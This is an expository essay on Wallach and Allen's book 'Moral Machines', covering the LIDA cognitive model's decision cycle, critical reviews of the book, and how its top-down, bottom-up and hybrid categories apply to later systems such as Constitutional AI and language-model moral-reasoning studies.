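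Wallach left open whether a machine needs emotions of its own. One reason to give it emotions is to make punishment effective, because a robot that feels nothing is unlikely to mind being switched off. But he thought designers might get a similar effect by making the machine treat a loss of power, or slower access to information, as a failure to reach its goals. A machine that could feel pain would also raise the question of its own rights. Allen noted that even Arkin, who considered robots' lack of fear and anger an advantage, saw a need for some kind of affective guidance. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues have argued for going much further, with a robot whose values arise from its own body and physiology and that learns moral emotions by observing others.

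### Bodies, social skill and other minds

Wallach argued that a computer without a body could not make certain moral decisions, because some forms of moral reasoning require one. He and Allen drew on the work of the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots have sensors that trigger simple behaviours directly, without calculating each action from an internal model of the world. Wallach and Allen also wrote that smell and touch supply information relevant to moral decisions (p. 150). In his 2010 review of the book, Vincent Wiegel gave this sentence as an example of a claim that needed references or further support. A care robot that smells gas or feels a patient flinch would be a supporting case. But since a gas detector can also smell gas, such cases show that a moral machine may need good sensors, not that it needs a body, as Wallach claimed.

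Social skill means recognising social cues and giving cues that people understand. In Wiegel's example, a touch on the shoulder may be friendly from an old college friend and aggressive from a supporter of a rival basketball team. A robot that registered only the touch could not tell whether anything was wrong. Wiegel thought the book should have said much more about how a machine would attach moral meaning to what it perceives. Allen added that a robot among people should be cooperative, "but not foolishly so," and that it has to deal with strangers as well as long-standing acquaintances, with dealings with strangers depending on local norms.

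A theory of mind is the ability to recognise that other people have beliefs and intentions different from one's own. If a patient refuses a tablet because she wrongly believes she has already taken it, a care robot with no theory of mind would record a refusal and might respect it, when she needs to be told the time. The roboticist Brian Scassellati was trying to build part of this ability into a robot, using a one-year-old child as his model. Wallach noted that all such projects face a difficulty, because engineers divide a faculty into small tasks that they can program and find out whether their theory of the faculty was right only when they put the pieces back together.

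Consciousness is harder to pin down, because the word can refer to a function or an experience. In the functional sense, a system is conscious of information when that information is available to all its parts. Wallach and colleagues think this helps an agent when no habit or instinct fits the situation. Their example is an animal that sees a predator too far away to trigger fight or flight. If it keeps paying attention, the animal may learn that a predator that has just eaten is no threat, and go back to feeding its young. They call this a moral decision because it involves a kind of valuing. That stretches the word "moral" a long way, since the animal seems merely prudent, but the same kind of attention would help a robot facing an unfamiliar dilemma.

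The philosopher Steve Torrance has argued that moral agency requires empathy, which a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain lacks. He also holds that only biological organisms can be sentient. Wallach and colleagues concede that if he is right, silicon machines will never have more than "a kind of deductive empathy", in which they infer what people feel. But they reply that many moral problems do not require empathy.

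A machine's need for emotions and other faculties beyond reason therefore depends on its job. Wallach wrote that financial systems could calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, while service robots in homes and hospitals would have to read people's emotions. He grouped driverless trains with the financial systems, and in 2011 he and his co-authors said that machines in constrained settings might need no supra-rational faculties. The division is not always clear, though, because the program that blocked Allen's card was a financial system and it failed by not taking the person at the pump into account.

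### How LIDA chooses an action

Wallach and Allen also wanted to show how these faculties could work together in one machine. In the book's eleventh chapter they turned to LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), a cognitive model that the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his colleagues had developed. LIDA extends an earlier program, IDA, which found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, which Wallach, Franklin and Allen published in 2010, gives the fullest account of this approach.

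Both programs are based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. Baars describes the mind as many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously. They compete for attention, and the winner's information is broadcast to all the others. Baars identifies this broadcast information with the contents of consciousness.

LIDA turns the theory into a cycle that repeats for as long as the agent runs. Imagine a LIDA-based care robot that offers a patient a tablet (the example is not from the paper):

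1. **Perceive.** The robot's sensors register shapes and sounds, and its perceptual memory recognises a tablet, a face and a frown. These call up related memories, such as the patient choking on a tablet yesterday. Small programs called codelets assemble everything into a model of the current situation.
2. **Compete for attention.** The model contains too much to deal with at once. Other codelets each look for one kind of information and form coalitions around what they find. One coalition might combine the frown with yesterday's choking, and another might concern a ringing telephone. The most strongly activated coalition wins.
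3. **Broadcast.** The winning information goes to the whole system, and above all to a store of possible actions. Each entry in the store has a context, an action and an expected result.
4. **Act.** The entries that fit the situation compete in turn, and the robot carries out one of them, perhaps by fetching water.

According to the model, a cycle takes roughly 300 milliseconds in people. Cycles overlap, so five to ten occur each second instead of only three. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence from neuroscience that is consistent with such cycles, but say that none of it is conclusive.

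Feelings supply all of LIDA's motivation. Each feeling is an item in perceptual memory with a positive or negative valence and a level of activation, which is its current strength. When the robot links the patient's choking with distress, the distress helps the coalition containing that link win attention, and then makes some actions more likely and others less likely. The agent's values consist largely of such links between feelings and people, objects or situations. Stronger feelings also increase learning up to a point, then interfere with it.

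Bad values can form in the same way as good ones. Wallach and colleagues note that an agent may come to associate negative feelings with anyone outside its own group, which is how prejudice starts. They also ask whether a feeling represented only by a symbol or a number can have the full significance of a bodily one. LIDA represents emotions, but its designers did not claim to know whether representing them would be enough.

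### Copying software from the office

LIDA can make most choices in a single cycle, including many with a moral side. Harder choices need deliberation, which takes many cycles. Franklin took the method from William James, who in 1890 described decisions as a contest between ideas that propose an action, object to it or support it.

The 2010 paper applies this to an employee whose company has bought a licence for Adobe Photoshop, and who feels an urge to copy the program onto a home computer. In LIDA, a proposer codelet brings the idea to consciousness, which starts a timer. If the timer runs out before an objection appears, the agent will almost certainly make the copy. But memory associates copying with stealing, so the proposal triggers the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector codelet brings the rule to consciousness, which stops and resets the timer. A supporter codelet then brings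 up the fact that the employee would use the program for work that benefits the company, and the timer starts again. Another objector brings up the fact that the employee would also use it for personal projects.

This could go on for ever, so the designers included safeguards. Each codelet gets weaker every time it reaches consciousness, and the timer runs for a little less time after each restart. To use invented numbers, a timer that started at three seconds and became a tenth shorter with each restart would leave about one second for objections after ten restarts. The designers also planned a supervising process that could call a halt, but had not yet built it.

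The mechanism explains how an agent can reach a decision in time, but not why the decision should be good. A strong urge can outlast a weak objection, and a deadline can force a choice while objections remain. No part of the process checks whether "mostly for work" is an adequate answer to "that would be stealing". Wallach and colleagues accepted in 2011 that the process might look like a battle of urges, but held that it counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. They added that a rule against killing could be very hard to override if it had strong links to feelings such as shame or fear. Whether the right rules had the right strength would then depend on the agent's upbringing.

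A rule that the agent applies often can become automatic. After enough similar cases, LIDA may form a new item in perceptual memory, such as "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", and link it to negative feelings. The next time copying might be tempting, the agent perceives this item, which stops the proposal to copy from arising. A permitted action can also become automatic. If a license allows a second copy at home, the agent has to deliberate about it at least once, but after enough repetitions it may copy the program in a single cycle.

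LIDA generally stops to deliberate only when a situation seems new. This saves time, but it is risky when a situation looks familiar but differs in a way that matters. For example, an agent used to a generous licence might keep copying after the company has bought a stricter one.

LIDA can learn from such mistakes. When it acts, it creates an expectation codelet, which draws attention to any difference between the predicted and actual results. That difference makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action. This gives the hybrid approach a definite mechanism for retraining reactions. Revising the principles themselves would require the agent to reflect on its own deliberation, which Wallach and colleagues considered far beyond what LIDA could do at the time.

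### How much of the moral agent exists?

In 2010 Franklin's group had some parts of LIDA running and had only designed others. Nobody had tested a LIDA-based moral agent, and Wallach and colleagues said it was impossible to judge its moral abilities without building one. Such an agent would need codelets that look for morally relevant information, such as the expressions of people affected by its actions, and nobody had designed these. LIDA had no theory of mind, and its designers had put off the problem of language. They also did not know whether the method would scale to complex situations. Above all, they described the model as morally neutral, because an agent built on it might act on strong impulses without considering anyone else.

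Work on LIDA continued. In *LIDA*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) presented it as an architecture for agents that replicate experiments on people and perform real-world tasks. In *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues counted some seventy-five papers about the model. Franklin also returned to ethics in a chapter with Madl, *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture* (2015), in a collection on building ethical systems for robots. It is not clear that anyone built and tested the full moral agent described in the 2010 paper.

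Other engineers have used LIDA's general design for different purposes. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses competition and broadcast to monitor health in language-model agents, treating them as an engineering pattern without claiming to model the mind. It also mentions an agent design inspired by LIDA and a system that uses global workspace theory to simulate speed dating and match people to jobs.

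### Why copy people?

Danielson thought Wallach and Allen gave too little reason for modelling machines on human morality. He wrote that people know more about human ethics than about any other kind, but know very little about how to construct it. Human morality also has to work in every kind of situation, while a machine with one job may need something much simpler. His example was Arkin's reliance on the rules of war.

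Danielson also argued that human morality could be the wrong model even if engineers knew how to copy it, because it treats all moral agents as equals and robots are expendable. A soldier can appeal to a right of self-defence to justify threatening or killing a non-combatant, but a robot has no such right and can accept being destroyed. He suggested learning from dogs instead. People trust dogs to follow some rules under some temptations, and still hold their owners responsible.

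Wallach and colleagues agreed that a machine need not imitate human thought to perform as well as a person. They chose the human model because, apart from some abilities in animals, it was the only one available for general intelligence or moral decision-making, and because brain science and psychology were producing much evidence about it. They also thought researchers had concentrated on single mechanisms, such as reasoning or moral sentiment, and neglected how these work together. A modular design like LIDA's can accept better components for memory or perception as they become available.

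Another of Wallach and Allen's reasons, discussed in the epilogue, was that trying to design moral machines affects how people understand themselves as moral agents. Looking back on the book for Carnegie Council, Wallach said that its subtext was how humans make moral decisions, and that this may have mattered even more than its explicit subject. Learning about human morality is a good reason for a scientist to build LIDA, but it doesn't give a manufacturer of driverless trains a reason to use it.

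Danielson's advice looks better for narrow jobs, and the 2011 paper nearly concedes this. A care robot is a harder case, because much of its job is understanding confused or frightened people. Even so, it may not need a complete human mind. Allen observed that dogs are in many respects more like humans than chimpanzees are in their ability to interact and cooperate with people. He thought engineers could learn a lot by studying which human signals dogs attend to and designing robots to use the same signals.

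## How was the book received, and how well has it lasted?

Early reviewers welcomed *Moral Machines* as an introduction and differed mainly over how much it offered people who already knew the field. Beavers, the most enthusiastic, called it a "must-read" and thought general readers would learn what engineers had tried and why machine morality already mattered. Danielson, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objected to its stress on autonomy and its human model but called the general framework "excellent". He approved of aiming at functional morality, because requiring full conscious agency would have ruled out artificial moral agents from the start. He concentrated on the framework because an early one can greatly influence later work. His example was Asimov's laws, which Asimov designed to generate stories and people still propose as rules for real robots.

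Wiegel called the book a clear success as an introduction but thought it might lack the depth to become the standard reference. He thought its many open questions partly reflected how young the field was. Other faults were avoidable, such as using "ethics" and "morality" interchangeably without saying why. On page 126, Wallach and Allen attribute the large number of modal logics (formal systems for reasoning about what is possible, necessary or obligatory) to the large number of moral theories, which Wiegel thought was a mistake about logic. He also considered the subtitle misleading, because nobody in the book teaches a robot right from wrong.

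### What the book left out

Wiegel's most serious complaint was that the book has no moral epistemology, an account of how a machine would come to know the moral significance of an act, such as a touch on the shoulder. Wallach and Allen raise the problem briefly in their tenth chapter, but Wiegel thought such an account was essential to any moral machine and perhaps the hardest part of building one.

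He connected it to a question the book avoids, which is whether moral properties depend on physical facts or are social conventions. The answer could affect the engineering. If convention decides what counts as an aggressive touch, a robot that learned in one city may misread people in another, and better sensors will not help. The robot would need a way to find out which conventions apply.

In 2012 the philosopher Michael Pritchard pointed to a different omission. Wallach and Allen write about gradual progress towards full moral agents, but he thought they neglected how a partly formed agent would develop. People take children's moral education seriously because adults carry serious responsibilities, and Pritchard asked whether anyone could give a comparable account of machines.

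The book discusses childhood as a model for training, but bringing up a child involves more than training. Parents let a child cross the road alone long before they let her look after a baby, and they are responsible for her in the meantime. A company with a half-trained care robot would similarly have to decide which tasks to give it and when to stop supervising it. Pritchard's objection is weaker against functional morality, because he describes artificial moral agents as machines that people can hold accountable, which Wallach and Allen did not require.

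Neither author appears to have answered Wiegel or Pritchard directly. A couple of years after the book, they published a reply to about half a dozen other criticisms. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen*, a conversation from around 2022, Allen said they thought the book had already dealt with all but one of these. The exception was Deborah Johnson's point that machines work within social arrangements where people often set the agenda, so designers should think about the whole arrangement.

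Wallach himself named another failing, that he and Allen had hidden a real disagreement by writing only what both could accept. Allen believes that engineers could in principle build a full moral agent, while Wallach doubts that computers can have some of the higher capacities involved. Several readers told Allen they wished the two had argued it out in the book.

### Who still uses the three headings?

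Researchers still sort machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, though they often credit something other than the book. *Principles2Plan* (2025), which describes software for turning ethical principles into plans, calls this division common. It lists work by Vanderelst and Winfield as top-down and work by Jiang and colleagues as bottom-up. Its example of a hybrid approach is the 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach that set out the scheme.

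Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, also cites Wallach and Allen's papers. He uses "top-down" for models that each encode a single theory and "bottom-up" for models that learn from people's judgments, including Guarini's network and MIT's Moral Machine, a website that asked the public about dilemmas for driverless cars. He classes LIDA as a hybrid and the 2000 paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser as top-down, although Allen recalls arguing in it that neither approach would work alone.

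Yaacov reports the criticism that hybrids like LIDA inherit "both top-down rigidity and bottom-up opacity" and offer no coherent moral framework. The criticism about the moral framework is fair, since Wallach and colleagues described LIDA as morally neutral. The charge of rigidity fits less well, because a strong enough urge can outlast any of LIDA's rules.

*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, which does credit the book, makes the worry about opacity more precise. If a machine learns from ordinary people which duties take priority, nobody may be able to tell how it ranked them, and it may also pick up prejudices. This need not happen, since the Andersons' medical adviser learned a principle that anyone could read. The paper proposes using explicit rules to make the decision and machine learning only to estimate the quantities those rules need. A bad estimate could still lead to a bad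 decision, even with a good rule. If the card-blocking program underestimates how much a refusal would hurt a stranded driver, it will block the payment.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objected that Allen and colleagues' hybrid was a useful teaching strategy but did not amount to genuine ethical reasoning. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), tries to teach a machine to reason. Her simulated agent has to carry a package across a bridge. People stand in its way, and some fall into the river and will drown unless it rescues them. An untaught agent ignores them. A "moral judge" tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule linking a person in the water to an obligation to help. Further feedback teaches it which obligation comes first when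 it cannot meet both.

In tests the agent learned these obligations and acted on them. The agent is a small working example of a machine Allen wanted, one that revises its principles after it acts. Allen had no method for deciding whether a reaction or a principle was at fault, and Dargasz leaves that decision to the judge. In her experiments the judge was a rule-based program, so someone had already decided which answers were right.

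The book's ideas also spread without its terms. In a 2018 talk, Wallach described hearing the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduce "value alignment", which at first meant that machines could learn human values by observing people. Wallach told him it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics, and Russell had no idea what he meant. The two later ran a project that brought AI researchers and ethicists into the same workshops.

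### Where do language models fit?

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI (no connection to Colin Allen) put online in 2021, was an early attempt to build a moral adviser from a language model. The institute trained it on people's judgments of everyday situations, and it gave short verdicts on whatever users typed in. Allen told Carnegie Council that it classed mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but genocide as acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. When he typed in a description of a project like Delphi, the verdict was that the project was unacceptable. He complained that the team had rejected top-down design because philosophers had never agreed on a theory, and had not considered a hybrid.

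Later models did much better without anyone programming a moral theory. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) write that researchers once expected moral understanding to require either a top-down theory in code or some way of learning values from people. But they say that training on internet text, followed by instruction and human feedback, was enough to solve at least some kinds of moral reasoning.

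Some of this ability seems to come from the text alone. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four models that had received no human feedback. Its algorithm labels moral claims true or false by searching for a set of labels that has no contradictions and in which the model can predict each label from the others. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgments, these labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time. Utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, were the hardest. One model, Mistral, improved from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons.

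All this looks bottom-up, but some companies also train models on written principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models. People write a set of principles, and a model receives a prompt, two possible answers and some of the principles. It chooses the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely, and many such choices become training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the AI does the ranking that human annotators would otherwise do, but that its feedback still depends on a document people wrote.

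Constitutional AI is top-down in that it starts from stated principles. But the book's definition also requires an algorithm that carries them out, and nobody writes one. The model learns the principles through examples. The method is closer to Allen's hybrid, since explicit principles guide the retraining. The main difference is that Allen's machine would learn from what happened to people, while the feedback model compares two pieces of text, so it can prefer the kinder refusal without learning what happened to the customer afterward.

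Companies also combine these methods differently. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) lists Constitutional AI and human feedback for Claude, human feedback and supervised reasoning for GPT-5.5, and AI feedback for Gemini. It suggests these training methods may explain some of the differences in the models' moral preferences, but does not test this.

Other systems also combine the categories. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses observations of real environments to generate detailed rules against undesirable behaviour there, then merges them into a constitution, so the robot's explicit rules come from data. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) instead adds moral theories to GPT-4o, a model that had already learned from vast amounts of text, to build one utilitarian and one rule-following chatbot. Both reliably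 gave answers that matched their theory.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that neither a purely top-down nor a purely bottom-up approach suits language models. It also rejects the simple hybrid in which a rule-based "governor" supervises a language model, and recommends adjusting principles and particular judgments to fit each other. The book's three categories still help to show where a system's moral content comes from, but they are less useful for classifying a whole language model, because it may acquire moral content at several stages of training.

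### Can a computer make a sophisticated moral decision now?

In a 2010 interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Allen said engineers were "a long way" from building hybrid moral agents sophisticated enough to act first and recalibrate afterwards. A year later he wrote that machines capable of following moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old".

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people. In the first experiment, models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published moral scenarios, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. The assessors judged which answer was better at identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and noticing missing information. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these, and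 GPT-4o did better on four.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words such as "steal". Three models were now significantly worse than the public at spotting what mattered. The results are scores on a scale where the public is zero, and a score of *s* means that

chance of beating the public's answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

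Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, so assessors would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. In the first experiment GPT-4o had scored 0.33, or about 58%. The gaps are modest, and the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario, which made the comparison harder for the models. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. All six models are now old, but the experiment supports Wiegel's point that whoever writes a tidy description of a moral problem has already done much of the recognising.

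Zhu and Lazar, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, reached a more favourable result with newer models. They used a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. Earlier tests had scored models' free-form answers against these rubrics, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write rubrics themselves. On 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0% of the philosophers' content, while its free-form answers covered 70.9%. GPT-5.4's rubrics covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6%. The models also raised many relevant considerations that the philosophers had missed.

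But Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, covered 86.2%, more than Gemini, even though its free-form answers scored only 53.5%. Listing considerations therefore seems to measure breadth of knowledge better than it measures judgment, and Zhu and Lazar agree that organising them into a sound answer is a separate task. They also cite research in which irrelevant emotional context changed models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

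*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that good answers do not show moral understanding or concern. Wallach and Allen could accept this, since they thought only behaviour mattered for practical design. By that standard, what Allen described as remote in 2011 took little more than a decade, since computers can now produce sophisticated moral analysis of written cases. But Kilov and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that models discuss moral concepts better than they apply them in decisions.

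### The predicted catastrophe

Wallach and Allen also made the bolder prediction that within a few years there would be "a catastrophic incident brought about by a computer system" making decisions without human oversight (p. 4, quoted in Beavers). That sentence sets no threshold of deaths or damage, so it is hard to say whether the prediction came true.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, about 18 months after the book came out, is one candidate. Automated trading helped drive US share prices down steeply within minutes, but they recovered most of the loss the same afternoon, so the event fits "without human oversight" better than "catastrophic".

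Deaths in cars with self-driving features are another possible match for the forecast, though an imperfect one, because the driver was supposed to be supervising. Allen said in the 2022 conversation that some people had died because they did not understand what "self-driving" means. He suggested that buyers could train in a simulator on situations where the software is likely to fail, much as pilots do, but he doubted that either manufacturers or drivers wanted this.

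The book described the poor state of speech recognition, and he also admitted that he would not have predicted how soon Apple would put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone.

### From moral machines to governance

By 2022 Wallach and Allen had shifted their focus from building moral machines to how people and machines work together. Wallach said that writing the book had shown them how many abilities moral decisions draw on, and how far computers were from having those abilities. Allen was working with the philosopher Brett Karlan on what they called machine wisdom, which largely means understanding the limits of one's own knowledge. Allen and Karlan wanted developers, marketers and users to have this wisdom.

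Allen gave the example of a Google game in which a program guessed what people were drawing. A friend told him that it got better as she played, but the program was not learning during the game. It had shown her drawings it recognised, and she had started to draw like them. Allen thought people often adapt to machines without noticing, and that this can cause ethical problems.

Ford (2025), in *Colin Allen*, returned to the book's distinction, interviewing Allen about top-down and bottom-up approaches as AI becomes more capable.

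Wallach moved further, into the governance of technology. His 2015 book *A Dangerous Master* argues that technological development risks escaping human control. He and Gary Marchant proposed coordinating committees, in which governments, companies and other groups would look for gaps in oversight and fill them with measures more flexible than legislation. They first imagined national committees, but Wallach then realised that Japan, Russia or China would be unlikely to join a project that the United States had started, so he began organising an international congress instead. It was due to meet in Prague in 2020, but the pandemic forced it online.

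Wallach's *A Dangerous Master* came out again in 2024. In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach*, he recalled wondering whether the book was still relevant, since he had written it before large language models existed. In 2026 he was still saying that generative models struggle to make moral decisions. He was also developing what he calls "tradeoff ethics", part of his work on how people will need to improve their moral intelligence to cope with AI, climate change and political instability.
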